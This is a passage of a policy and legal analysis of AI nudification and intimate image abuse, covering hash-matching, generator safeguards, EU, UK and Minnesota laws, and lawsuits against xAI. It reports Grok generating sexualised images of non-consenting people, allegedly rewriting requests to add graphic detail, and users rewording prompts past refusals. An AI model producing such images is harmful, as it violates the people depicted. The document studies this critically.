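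The government wants the trusted flagger under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to verify that images are non-consensual. It intends to choose the Revenge Porn Helpline for the role, which SWGfL also runs and which says it has removed more than 300,000 images from the internet.

The register itself is less certain. Ministers have the power to create one, along with fees, penalties and duties on companies, but they must first study how it would work and may decide against it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the duties could include making internet service providers share their hashes with the register. SWGfL's *Government Includes NCII Register in the Crime and Policing Bill Amendments* welcomes the plan but says it is still unclear who would oversee the register and what would happen to sites that ignore it.

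Broadband companies would need more than hashes. Most web traffic is encrypted, so they can see which site a customer visits but usually not the pictures. They could block a whole site that refuses to remove listed images, but not a single image on a site that also hosts lawful material. The register would therefore have to supply site addresses as well, and somebody would have to decide when a site contains enough abuse to justify blocking it.

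### Who may add a picture, and how to get one off

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, assesses each picture before adding its hash to its list. The IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes. StopNCII instead takes the word of the person who submits the hash, which protects privacy but also lets people lie. A man could list the paid photos of an adult performer who left him, and a political activist could list an embarrassing picture of an opponent.

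Ofcom's code deals with the second case well. It separates verified hashes, which somebody has checked against the picture, from unverified ones. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the company must review the upload as possibly illegal. It may then delete later matches automatically if it is confident in the results. A reviewer who sees a politician in a suit will reject the match, and the company should then take steps to have the hash removed from the list.

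The performer's case is harder because the reviewer will see a genuine nude and cannot tell from it whether she consented. The reviewer may well approve the hash, and the software may then delete every later copy. The best evidence of consent is often the uploader's identity. If a site has verified that the account belongs to the woman in the picture, a match on her own upload should go to a human reviewer, who should normally leave it up. Ofcom's code does not spell out this exception, and adding it would be useful.

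No published figure shows how often people add lawful images to the hash list. The adult industry has the most to lose from such mistakes, and its US trade body, the Free Speech Coalition, urges companies to join StopNCII.org in *Integrating StopNCII.org Into Your Platform*. That is some evidence that the industry considers the risk tolerable, although joining also helps its members' reputations, and a wrong match would hurt individual performers more than the companies.

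Checking every picture before listing it would prevent many false entries. But someone would have to look at each one, and some victims would avoid the service rather than allow that. Ofcom's approach postpones the check until a match occurs, so most listed pictures never need one. This seems the better compromise for StopNCII. A government register that could lead internet providers to block whole sites needs stronger proof, and there the Helpline's prior verification is worth the loss of privacy. Victims who don't want that check could still use StopNCII.

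Sharing hashes between companies can also spread a mistake. If Meta wrongly removes a photo from a breast cancer campaign and shares its hash, other platforms may delete the photo too. An appeal to Meta restores only that post, so the shared list has to be corrected as well. Ofcom expects companies to take reasonable steps to correct it once they find that a hash is wrong. A harmless upload may approximately match the hash of an abusive picture that belongs on the list, so the code lets a company treat the upload as proof that the listed hash is wrong only if the two hashes match exactly.

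Appeals matter most to people who earn money from their pictures. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) tells companies to consider whether a mistake would make someone lose income or access to the service, and how quickly they could reverse it. It also tells them to use more human review when they set the software to catch more copies, and to look for copies the software missed. As with removal after a report, the company can keep the picture offline during an appeal.

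### Private and encrypted messages

Ofcom's hash-matching measure covers only content that users communicate publicly, so it excludes pictures they send privately to friends. Messaging apps are still a focus of Ofcom's enforcement programme because they carry a high risk of this abuse. If an app is end-to-end encrypted, the company could not check private pictures on its servers even if the measure covered them.

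It could instead put the software on each user's phone and compare pictures before encrypting them. Apple announced such a system in 2021 to detect CSAM in users' photos as they were uploaded to its cloud storage, and abandoned it the next year after security researchers and privacy groups strongly criticized it. They objected that once a phone can check private pictures against a secret list, a government can demand that the company add other pictures to the list. False matches are also more serious in private messages, because a moderator would have to look at an intimate picture that a couple had lawfully sent each other.

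Supporters of scanning reply that the company would learn about a picture only if it matched the list, and that without scanning, victims have no protection where much of the sharing takes place. This argument is stronger for CSAM, which nobody may lawfully send, than for adult images. The Online Safety Act likewise allows Ofcom to order services to use approved technology to find CSAM, even in private messages, but does not give it the same power over intimate images of adults. Ofcom cannot use the CSAM power yet. It gave ministers its advice in May 2026, but they still have to set minimum accuracy standards, and technologies that meet them must then be accredited.

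A phone could do a limited version of the check without reporting the result to anyone. If a picture matched one on the list, the app could refuse to send it or show a warning. This would stop some casual sharing and avoid human review of couples' pictures, but it would not settle the dispute over who controls the list.

### Why a new fake has no hash

Hash matching can block only pictures that somebody has already made and listed. This is a modest limitation for a leaked photo, because there may be only one original and the person depicted often has it. As soon as a former partner threatens to post it, she can submit its hash and block the first upload on every member platform.

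The person depicted in a generated image usually doesn't have the file. StopNCII accepts AI-generated images, and Wright says the tool can block a picture before anyone shares it. That is true if a blackmailer has sent the victim the fake. But if a stranger made it from her holiday photo, she can't hash it until she finds it, and by then it is probably already online.

Listing one fake's hash does not protect her from the next fake, because image generators typically start from random noise and give a different picture each time, even from the same photo and request. Two fakes based on one photo may share a pose and background, and a perceptual hash might occasionally match them. A platform could loosen its matching settings to make a match more likely, but it would then risk flagging the original holiday photo, which has the same pose and background.

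The Grok surge shows how large this gap is. X was already listed as a StopNCII member when the surge began, but hash matching could not have stopped Grok's account from posting a new sexualised picture, because no hash list contained it. At best, it could have kept copies off other platforms after the women in the pictures found and listed them.

STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* reports a similar complaint from survivors, who want websites to take responsibility instead of leaving victims to search for their own pictures. Jess Smith of Ofcom replied that, under the new measure, "you need to report it once". That is a fair description for copies on services that use the list, but victims would have to report each new generated image separately.

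Other software could compare more than a picture's layout. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* places matching methods on a scale, from exact hashes through PDQ to machine-learning systems that classify pictures by what they show. Systems further along the scale catch more but need more computing power. If a woman registered her face with a platform, for example, the platform could send a moderator any nude picture that appeared to show her. This might catch a new fake at its first upload.

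It would also require platforms to hold face data on people who may never have joined them, and to compare those faces with pictures of everyone else. EU and UK data protection law restricts this processing but can allow it with explicit consent. Limiting the comparison to nude pictures and to people who have registered for it would reduce the intrusion. Lawful pictures of people who look like someone registered would still be held for review, and a victim who didn't know that she was a target would have no reason to register.

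None of these methods works before someone uploads the picture. If the user made it with a generation service, the operator of that service is the only company that could have checked it earlier.

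## Safety duties on services that generate images

A generation service has the photo, the request and the finished picture before anyone else can see it, so it can block an intimate image that nobody has reported and no hash list contains. In 2026 the EU, the UK and Minnesota each passed a law aimed at services that fail to do this. The laws differ most in the consequences for a company that tries to block these images but sometimes fails.

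### What a service can check

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the main safeguards in its preamble, starting with the training data. A developer can remove pornography before training, so the model learns little about drawing naked bodies. Filtering also makes the model worse at medical illustration and classical painting, and it does not always work. Ding and colleagues cite models that could still produce CSAM after filtering. A company that rents somebody else's model cannot use this safeguard.

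A developer can also train a model to refuse. This suits chatbots, where a language model reads the request before any picture is made and can distinguish "take off her coat" in a ski photo from a request to undress someone. Users often get past refusals by rewording the request, so many services add separate software that checks the request, the uploaded photo or both.

Checking the prompt and the uploaded image together is more useful than checking either alone. "Make the dress transparent" is an ordinary request when the image is a drawing of a mannequin, but an abusive one when it is a photo of a colleague. A service can refuse any edit that would uncover a real person in an uploaded photo. That rule is simple to apply, but it also stops people from making such edits to photos of themselves.

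An output check examines the picture before the user receives it. It works however the user phrased the request, and it catches nudity that nobody asked for. A check that looks only for nudity will pass a photo of a clothed woman that has been altered to show her in a bikini, but one that also compares the result with the original photo can detect that she is wearing less.

Most nudification services have no real consent check. The anti-violence organisation RAINN told Minnesota legislators about a study in which fewer than half of these apps asked whether the person had agreed, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Asking achieves little, because the user can lie. An effective check would have to reach the person in the photo, for instance by having her record a short video of herself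 that software compares with the picture. This would be slow and would require the service to collect face data.

Account bans matter because users can keep trying after a refusal. Suppose a service's checks miss 1% of abusive requests, independently of earlier attempts. A user who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one abusive image. If the service closes the account after three refused requests, the chance falls to about 3%, unless the user opens another account.

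### How well the safeguards have worked

Few companies publish how often their safeguards fail. The best outside evidence on a mainstream service comes from Reuters, whose reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another to Grok in January 2026, after X had announced its new limits, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused nearly identical requests. The test was small and the reporters were looking for failures, so the results do not show how often Grok fails in ordinary use. But the difference between companies is too large to be chance, and it shows that better safeguards were available at the time.

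Rivals' products can be misused despite their refusals. *WIRED* found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis in images. An openly abusive request is easier to refuse than one that resembles a fashion edit.

After xAI restricted the @Grok account in January, AI Forensics found far fewer pictures of people in minimal attire there. But Grok's app and website had much weaker safeguards and could still produce full nudity.

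xAI reports a good deal of enforcement. In a lawsuit against a user, the company stated that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, the US centre that receives reports of child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. These numbers show that xAI looks for abuse of children and acts on it. They could also reflect how much of it there is. To tell these apart, xAI would need to publish how many requests it received and how many produced a picture, and the figures cover child abuse, which says little about images of adults.

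### The EU's two triggers for providers

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the EU prohibits outright. Both apply from 2 December 2026. One covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent.

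Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover generating the image. A woman who agreed to pose for a nude photograph has not thereby agreed to an AI version of it. The ban does not apply to cartoonish pictures or to changes that expose nothing more, such as brightening an existing nude photo.

The AI Act separates the provider, which puts a system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A provider breaks the new rule in either of two situations:

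- **Intended purpose.** Generating this material is what the system is for. Nudification services fall here, and the only lawful version is one that can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person depicted.
- **Foreseeable output without adequate safeguards.** The system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

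The second situation is the important one for general-purpose services. The outcome has to be reproducible, so a single freak result isn't enough. A provider also isn't responsible under this clause for what someone achieves only by substantially modifying the system. But finding a prompt that works doesn't modify the system, and under the preamble, providers should plan for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards.

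Article 5 and the preamble are in some tension over how good the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. An EU law's preamble guides its interpretation but is not binding, so a strict court could hold providers to Article 5's higher standard. The state of the art will also change, and a service that only screens requests will look careless if most others come to compare the finished picture with the upload.

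The rule for deployers is much narrower and prohibits only using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A photo studio that accidentally gets a nude result from an image editor with weak safeguards does not break it.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home is outside the ban. He has to be dealt with under national criminal law, which in some member states covers sharing such images but not making them. In practice the ban applies to companies, which can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The person depicted receives none of the fine but can still use whatever remedies national law provides.

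### Section 66I and "all reasonable steps"

Section 99 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence, section 66I, to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026. A person commits it by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, and a purported intimate image is one that looks like a photo or film of an adult in an intimate state but is not genuine. A separate offence covers tools for making child sexual abuse material.

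The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use, so prosecutors do not have to show what the defendant intended. An app that advertises undressing people in photos clearly meets it. For a general image editor, the circumstances would include how it was promoted, what people commonly did with it and what its operator knew. A service that behaved today as Grok did in early January, when millions of people could see what the @Grok account was producing, would be at greater legal risk than one that failed occasionally.

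Consent appears only in the defence, not in the offence itself. Defendants must prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent the thing being used to create such images without consent. An operator with a dependable consent check could use this defence even if it openly sold the service for making nudes.

The word "all" makes the defence demanding. Even if a company trained its model to refuse, screened requests and banned abusers, a prosecutor could still point to one affordable step it skipped, such as checking finished pictures. Under the EU rule, the safeguards only have to be adequate as a whole. But a British prosecutor must first prove the "for use" element beyond reasonable doubt, so companies that make ordinary image-editing software may never need the defence.

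The maximum sentence is three years in prison and an unlimited fine. A company can only be fined, but a director or manager who consented to the offence, or knowingly let it happen, is also guilty. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months for it must follow the notification rules for sex offenders. That threat to individuals may worry the executives of a British company more than a fine would, but it means less to an operator abroad. The offence covers what UK nationals and UK-incorporated bodies do overseas. For a foreign company, prosecutors would have to show that it was supplying its service in England and Wales, and then find someone to charge.

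The Act has special rules for internet companies that merely carry or store what users provide, which matter mostly to sites hosting models.

### Minnesota's HF 1606

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, is the shortest and strictest of the three. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, application, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image, and from nudifying images for them. It also bans advertising such a service.

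To nudify is to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part not visible in the original picture. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person shown. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the groin and inner thigh, as well as the genitals, buttocks and breasts.

The law contains no exception for consent and no defence for a company that tried to prevent the image. Its one exemption covers tools that need the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. This includes compositing a picture by hand in Photoshop but not typing a sentence into an editor.

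The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Unlike the British and EU laws, HF 1606 also lets the person depicted sue the operator for punitive damages, legal fees and up to three times the actual damages. Penalties paid to the state go towards services for crime victims.

| | EU, Article 5 | England and Wales, section 66I | Minnesota, HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|---|
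| Who is covered | Providers, and deployers other than private users | Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a generator | Anyone who owns or controls the service; also its advertisers |
| Trigger | For providers, intended purpose or foreseeable output with inadequate safeguards; for deployers, deliberate use | A reasonable person would think it was made or supplied for this use | A user can nudify an image with it |
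| Consent | Explicit consent makes the image lawful | Relevant only to the defence | Irrelevant |
| Defence or exemption | Reasonable and adequate safeguards, unless the system is meant for this use | All reasonable steps, which the defendant must prove | Only for tools that need technical skill |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 3 years in prison and an unlimited fine | $500,000 per access, download or use, plus damages |

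### An ordinary editor with an imperfect filter

A hypothetical company runs a general photo editor that people use to restore family pictures and change backgrounds. Each year it also receives 10,000 requests to undress a real person. Its checks stop 99% of them, and the other 100 each produce a realistic nude.

The company did not intend this output but could foresee it, so in the EU the argument would be about whether the output is reproducible and whether the safeguards are adequate. If the 100 failures are scattered accidents, the company has a good answer. But if most of them come from users writing in a language that the filter handles badly, anyone can reproduce them. Competitors' results would matter too, since stopping 99% looks respectable if similar services do about the same and poor if they stop 99.9%.

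In England, the company would probably succeed in arguing that no reasonable person would think it supplied the editor for making intimate images. If that argument failed, it would have to account for the steps it had not taken.

Neither argument helps in Minnesota. About 1.7% of Americans live there, so if all the users and victims were American, perhaps two of the 100 pictures would involve Minnesotans. The maximum penalty would be $1 million, or more if a court counted accessing the tool and downloading the result separately. Because $500,000 per violation is only a maximum, the company could ask for less on the grounds that it had tried hard. It could also argue that a service which blocks a type of request does not "allow" the few that get through, but no court has accepted that reading, and the state's brief against xAI did not propose it.

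Suppose somebody posts a working method for generating intimate images with the service on a forum, and the company hears about it but does nothing for a month. Its position in the EU becomes much worse, because providers must correct misuse that they observe or learn of from reports. In England it could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps. Under Minnesota's HF 1606, the delay would change only the number of violations and perhaps the size of the penalties. The law's main weakness as a safety rule is that careful and careless companies are equally in breach, although it does give them a reason to have fewer failures.

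The difference corresponds to the one between negligence and strict liability. Shavell's argument predicts that a company that has to pay for every failure has a reason to offer less of the product, as well as to make it safer. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* described Minnesota users getting a different product before the courts had settled anything. For people who fear being pictured this way, the law is working. But the suspension also affects people who wanted the same tool for something lawful, and it isn't clear how much lawful editing xAI had to switch off.

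The three laws also treat bikini images differently, and these made up much of the output in the Grok surge. The EU ban covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini. English law covers more of these pictures because it treats a person shown in only underwear as being in an intimate state. Minnesota's law includes the inner thigh, so it covers nearly all of them, as well as many images that wouldn't embarrass anyone.

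### The free-speech case against the Minnesota law

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. It did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing fake nudes of real people. Its complaint rests on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and its main argument is overbreadth, that the law bans too much lawful expression along with the abuse.

Minnesota's ban on AI nudification could lead companies to withdraw whole tools, including their lawful uses, which lawyers call a chilling effect. First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff described the problem in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A company can owe half a million dollars for an image even if the person in it agreed, and even if the company did not know about the image and had tried to stop it. Kosseff thought xAI had strong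 arguments in the lawsuit, and that the lack of a consent element was probably the most important.

xAI gave examples of pictures it said the law would catch, including shirtless men and a satirical image of two politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares HF 1606 with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's Supreme Court upheld that law in 2020. The court declined to create a new category of unprotected speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which asks whether a law is the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. The law met that test because it was narrow. It defined the images precisely, required intentional sharing, applied only where the person had not consented, and had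 seven exemptions, including ones for journalism, medicine and education. HF 1606 defines the images but requires neither intent nor lack of consent, and its single exemption covers none of those activities.

Masnick also objects to people defending the law as a measure against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which was already illegal and which HF 1606 never mentions. He thinks a law limited to AI-generated CSAM might have survived.

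The comparison is strong but not conclusive, because the older law punished individuals for sharing images, while HF 1606 is a civil rule about what a product may do. The state's reply depends on that distinction.

### The state's reply

Ellison's office first argued that xAI is the wrong party to bring the challenge. Users create the pictures, and xAI forbids them to nudify real people, so the company can't claim to be protecting their right to do it. The office also argued that xAI supplies a tool and is not itself speaking. It relied on cases in which courts judged software by what it does. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that broke DVD copy protection, even though computer code can also express ideas.

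If the law regulates a tool, a court should apply intermediate scrutiny. The state then only has to show that the law serves a substantial interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The office said the law meets the second requirement because people can make lawful nude pictures in other ways, such as a consenting adult taking a photograph or a satirist using Photoshop.

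That answer works better for photographs than for satire. People now make much of their political imagery with AI tools, and a cartoonist who isn't skilled with Photoshop loses the chance to make the joke. The office also argued that satire is exempt because the law covers only pictures realistic enough that people would believe the body part belongs to the person shown. But viewers can believe that a politician's bare chest is real and still see that the scene is a joke, so the exemption is narrower than the state suggests.

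The office's own example supports xAI's argument. The office explained that the law does not cover a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo, but does cover a fully clothed man whom AI depicts wearing one. There is a case for giving people control over such pictures, but a law that does so is much broader than one against fake nudes and harder to defend as the least restrictive option.

The state's argument about alternatives is stronger. xAI said that Minnesota could rely on existing laws against sharing, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Those laws work only if someone finds the picture and a platform removes it, or if the police can identify the culprit, but the harm to the person depicted begins when the image is made. The office compared relying on removal to putting buckets under a leak without stopping it. Three women told legislators how a man they had trusted for years made fakes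 of them and dozens of others. One of the three, Jessica Guistolise, learned that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account.

On strict liability, the office argued from xAI's own enforcement figures that a company able to count abuse on this scale cannot claim ignorance. It added that xAI's evidence showed the company could switch off the editing feature selectively. These arguments work well against xAI but poorly against a small company with a careful filter and a handful of failures.

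The office also had a procedural advantage because xAI brought a facial challenge, an attack on the whole law before anyone had enforced it. To win, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The law can constitutionally be applied to child abuse imagery and non-consensual nudes, and xAI offered no figures for how much protected expression it would also cover.

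A consent exception and a defence like the EU's would remove most of the objections. They would also make the state's present rule more complicated, and enforcers would have to prove that a filter was inadequate, which needs information that only the company has. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since xAI and its critics agree about fake nudes made without consent.

### *xAI v. Ellison* in the courts

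xAI asked for an emergency order against Minnesota's nudify ban on 29 July, three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. Judge Donovan Frank of the federal court in Minnesota refused in his *Order* (2026), because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. In August the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

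On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the lawsuit. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted that Frank did not rule on the First Amendment question. He called the constitutional issues complex and said he would address them when he decided the state's motion to dismiss. A few days later he declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

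On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended Minnesota's AI nudification ban by granting xAI an injunction while the appeal continues. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

The result is a little surprising, because in February the same court let Minnesota keep enforcing a law against election deepfakes. The court did so because the legislator challenging that law had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. xAI had waited less than three months. In its appeal, it disputed that it had delayed at all and said that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota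 law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts usually consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, so the judges may have seen merit in xAI's case, but they gave no reasons.

The order's reach is also uncertain. Press reports describe the law as on hold, but xAI had asked the district court to stop enforcement against xAI, and Ellison is the only defendant. An order against an attorney general does not normally prevent private people from suing, so a person depicted might still be able to seek damages under the law, at least from companies other than xAI.

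By early December, no court appeared to have decided whether HF 1606 violates the First Amendment. It was also unclear whether making an image with AI counts as the company's speech, the user's or both, which level of scrutiny applies, and whether Minnesota's courts would read the list of intimate parts more narrowly. Another open question was whether Section 230, which gives services immunity for carrying other people's content, would protect a company. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories in xAI's suit, and HF 1606 does not change Section 230. A company facing a penalty could argue that the user supplied the content, and a court would have to decide whether a picture generated by the company's own model counts as someone else's content.

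### Regulators and Grok

None of these three laws was in force when Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images, so regulators used laws written for other purposes. Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026 to examine whether X had assessed the risks to British users and taken down illegal content quickly. The investigation was still open in October.

The Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, along with search engines and pornography sites. X is plainly covered, but Grok's separate app and website were much harder to bring under the Act. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on them because of how the Act treats chatbots. Testers continued to get the most explicit pictures from the app and website.

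The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks before they introduce important new features, and the Commission is examining whether X did so before adding Grok's image tools. The Commission's previous case against X took two years and ended in a €120 million fine in December 2025. Like Ofcom's case, the new one concerns X's conduct as a platform, so it largely doesn't cover images that Grok's own app generates for a user who doesn't share them.

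Data protection law applies even if nobody publishes a fake nude, because making one from an identifiable woman's photo uses her personal data. The company running the model is responsible for its part in that use. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU, opened one on 17 February. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

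Canada's Privacy Commissioner found against both companies in June but cannot fine them under Canada's privacy law. When the parties did not reach agreement, the Commissioner's remaining option was to ask the Federal Court for an order, so the investigation could end with the matter still "unresolved".

Data protection law is also limited as a safety rule because it was not written for image generators and so does not specify which checks a service needs. Each regulator has to work those out from general principles such as fairness and a lawful basis for using the data. The new EU ban is more specific and covers images made in private on Grok's app as well as those posted on X. Regulators cannot use it to punish what Grok did in January, because it did not apply until December. Its first test against a mainstream service will depend on whether regulators can obtain the service's records of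 what users asked for and received.

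## Lawsuits against the companies whose systems produced the images

People whose photos Grok had altered began suing xAI in January 2026, months before any regulator reached a decision. Unlike a government fine, a lawsuit can compensate them, and a court can also order the company to change its product. In the United States, Section 230 will probably end most of the claims early if courts treat a generated image as the user's content. If they treat it as the company's own, the plaintiffs still have to prove that the company committed a wrong, such as releasing a badly designed product.

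### Whose content is a generated image?

Section 230 protects a service only against claims over information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online. Because of the words "in part", one image can have two providers, and a company that is one of them has no immunity for it.

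Almost every website helps develop what its users post, if only by laying it out on a page. Courts therefore ask whether the company contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. The leading example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2008. The site required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles. It remained immune for what users wrote in a blank text box, because it had not pushed them to write anything unlawful.

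A social network that hosts a finished fake is like the blank box. If a man makes a nude of a colleague on his own computer and posts it, the network contributes only storage and an audience, so it keeps its immunity unless an exception applies. Recommending the post to other users usually doesn't change that. Courts are divided, though, and in 2024 one appeals court let claims over TikTok's recommendations proceed, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of recent cases.

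An image is harder to classify when a user uploads a clothed photo and asks a service to undress the person in it. The company can argue that everything wrongful about the result came from the user, who chose the woman, knew that she had not consented and asked for nudity. It can add that its service is a neutral tool, because the same picture would have been lawful if the woman had requested it herself. The woman can answer that the picture is abusive because it shows her with a naked body, and that the model drew that body, since the user supplied only an ordinary photo and a few words.

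Her argument seems the better one, because the test is who contributed to the unlawful part of the content, and the user's idea does not cancel the company's contribution. The argument would fail if the user had uploaded a leaked nude and asked the service to brighten it, since the picture was already abusive. It would be strongest if the user had asked for something innocent and received a nude. *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, 2026), which opened one of the suits against xAI, alleges that this happened in August 2025, when a reporter asked Grok for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, without asking it to undress her, and received topless videos.

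The company's contribution is also larger if its software rewrites a request before the model acts on it. Jess Asato, a British MP who is suing SpaceXSI (xAI's current name) in London, says the company has admitted rewriting users' requests "to add its own graphic details", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Section 230 does not apply in Britain, but similar evidence would help an American plaintiff.

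The @Grok account published its pictures itself. xAI would struggle to argue that those posts were the users', because users had not seen the pictures before they appeared. Its best reply is that the account posted only what users had publicly told it to make. But Section 230 protects companies that carry other people's information, and a user who requests a picture has not supplied the picture that results.

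X Corp. has a better defence because it could argue that the account's posts were xAI's content and that X only hosted them. A court might not accept that argument because the two companies have the same owner. Both California class actions against xAI name xAI companies as defendants but not X Corp.

### What courts have decided about AI output

The closest ruling to date concerns investment fraud. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, the plaintiffs had been drawn by Facebook and Instagram advertisements into a scheme to inflate Chinese penny stocks. They alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to write some of the false claims and to produce images for the scammers. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for Northern California, refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had given the tool the idea, but that the language it produced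 "is still the creation of Meta". Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* says the decision can be read to mean that Section 230's immunity does not cover new material from a model.

Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, on the same day. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the scammers wrote, and he held that Section 230 protects that kind of distribution. Under the two rulings, a company can be liable for what its AI generates but not for distributing what users made.

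*Bouck* gives the people suing xAI only limited support. Seeborg was deciding whether the case could continue, so he assumed the allegations were true and made no finding about what Meta's tool had written. On 11 June he dismissed the case anyway, because a federal securities law bars this type of state-law suit over misleading statements about shares. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's ruling, but both California suits against xAI are in Seeborg's court.

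Courts have decided most other cases about AI output on grounds other than Section 230. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a family's claims over a teenager's conversations with a chatbot go ahead because the company plausibly owed a duty of care. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same month, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. The court found that no reasonable reader would have taken the statements as fact, given OpenAI's warnings, and that the company's work on reducing errors showed it had not been negligent.

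Quinn Emanuel concludes that plaintiffs do better when they challenge a system's design than when they challenge what a company published. This approach predates generative AI. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents whose sons had died in a speeding car sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court reasoned that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on its role as a publisher.

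Congress could settle the matter. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would remove the immunity for any claim involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. The wording is so broad that a network that used AI to caption a user's photo might lose its immunity for the photo as well. The Deepfake Liability Act, a House bill of December 2025, would instead make a platform's immunity depend on having reasonable processes against abusive deepfakes. Other members want to repeal Section 230. None of these bills appears to have become law.

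### The three main suits against xAI

Three US suits test these arguments on Grok's images. The table sets out the claims, all of which the plaintiffs still have to prove.

| | St. Clair | Doe | Tennessee suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | 15 January, New York | 23 January, Northern California | 16 March, Northern California |
| Plaintiffs | Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk | Four people using pseudonyms, for a proposed class | Five people depicted as children, for a proposed class |
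| Defendants | xAI's holding company | Two xAI companies | Two xAI companies and, since July, Stability AI |
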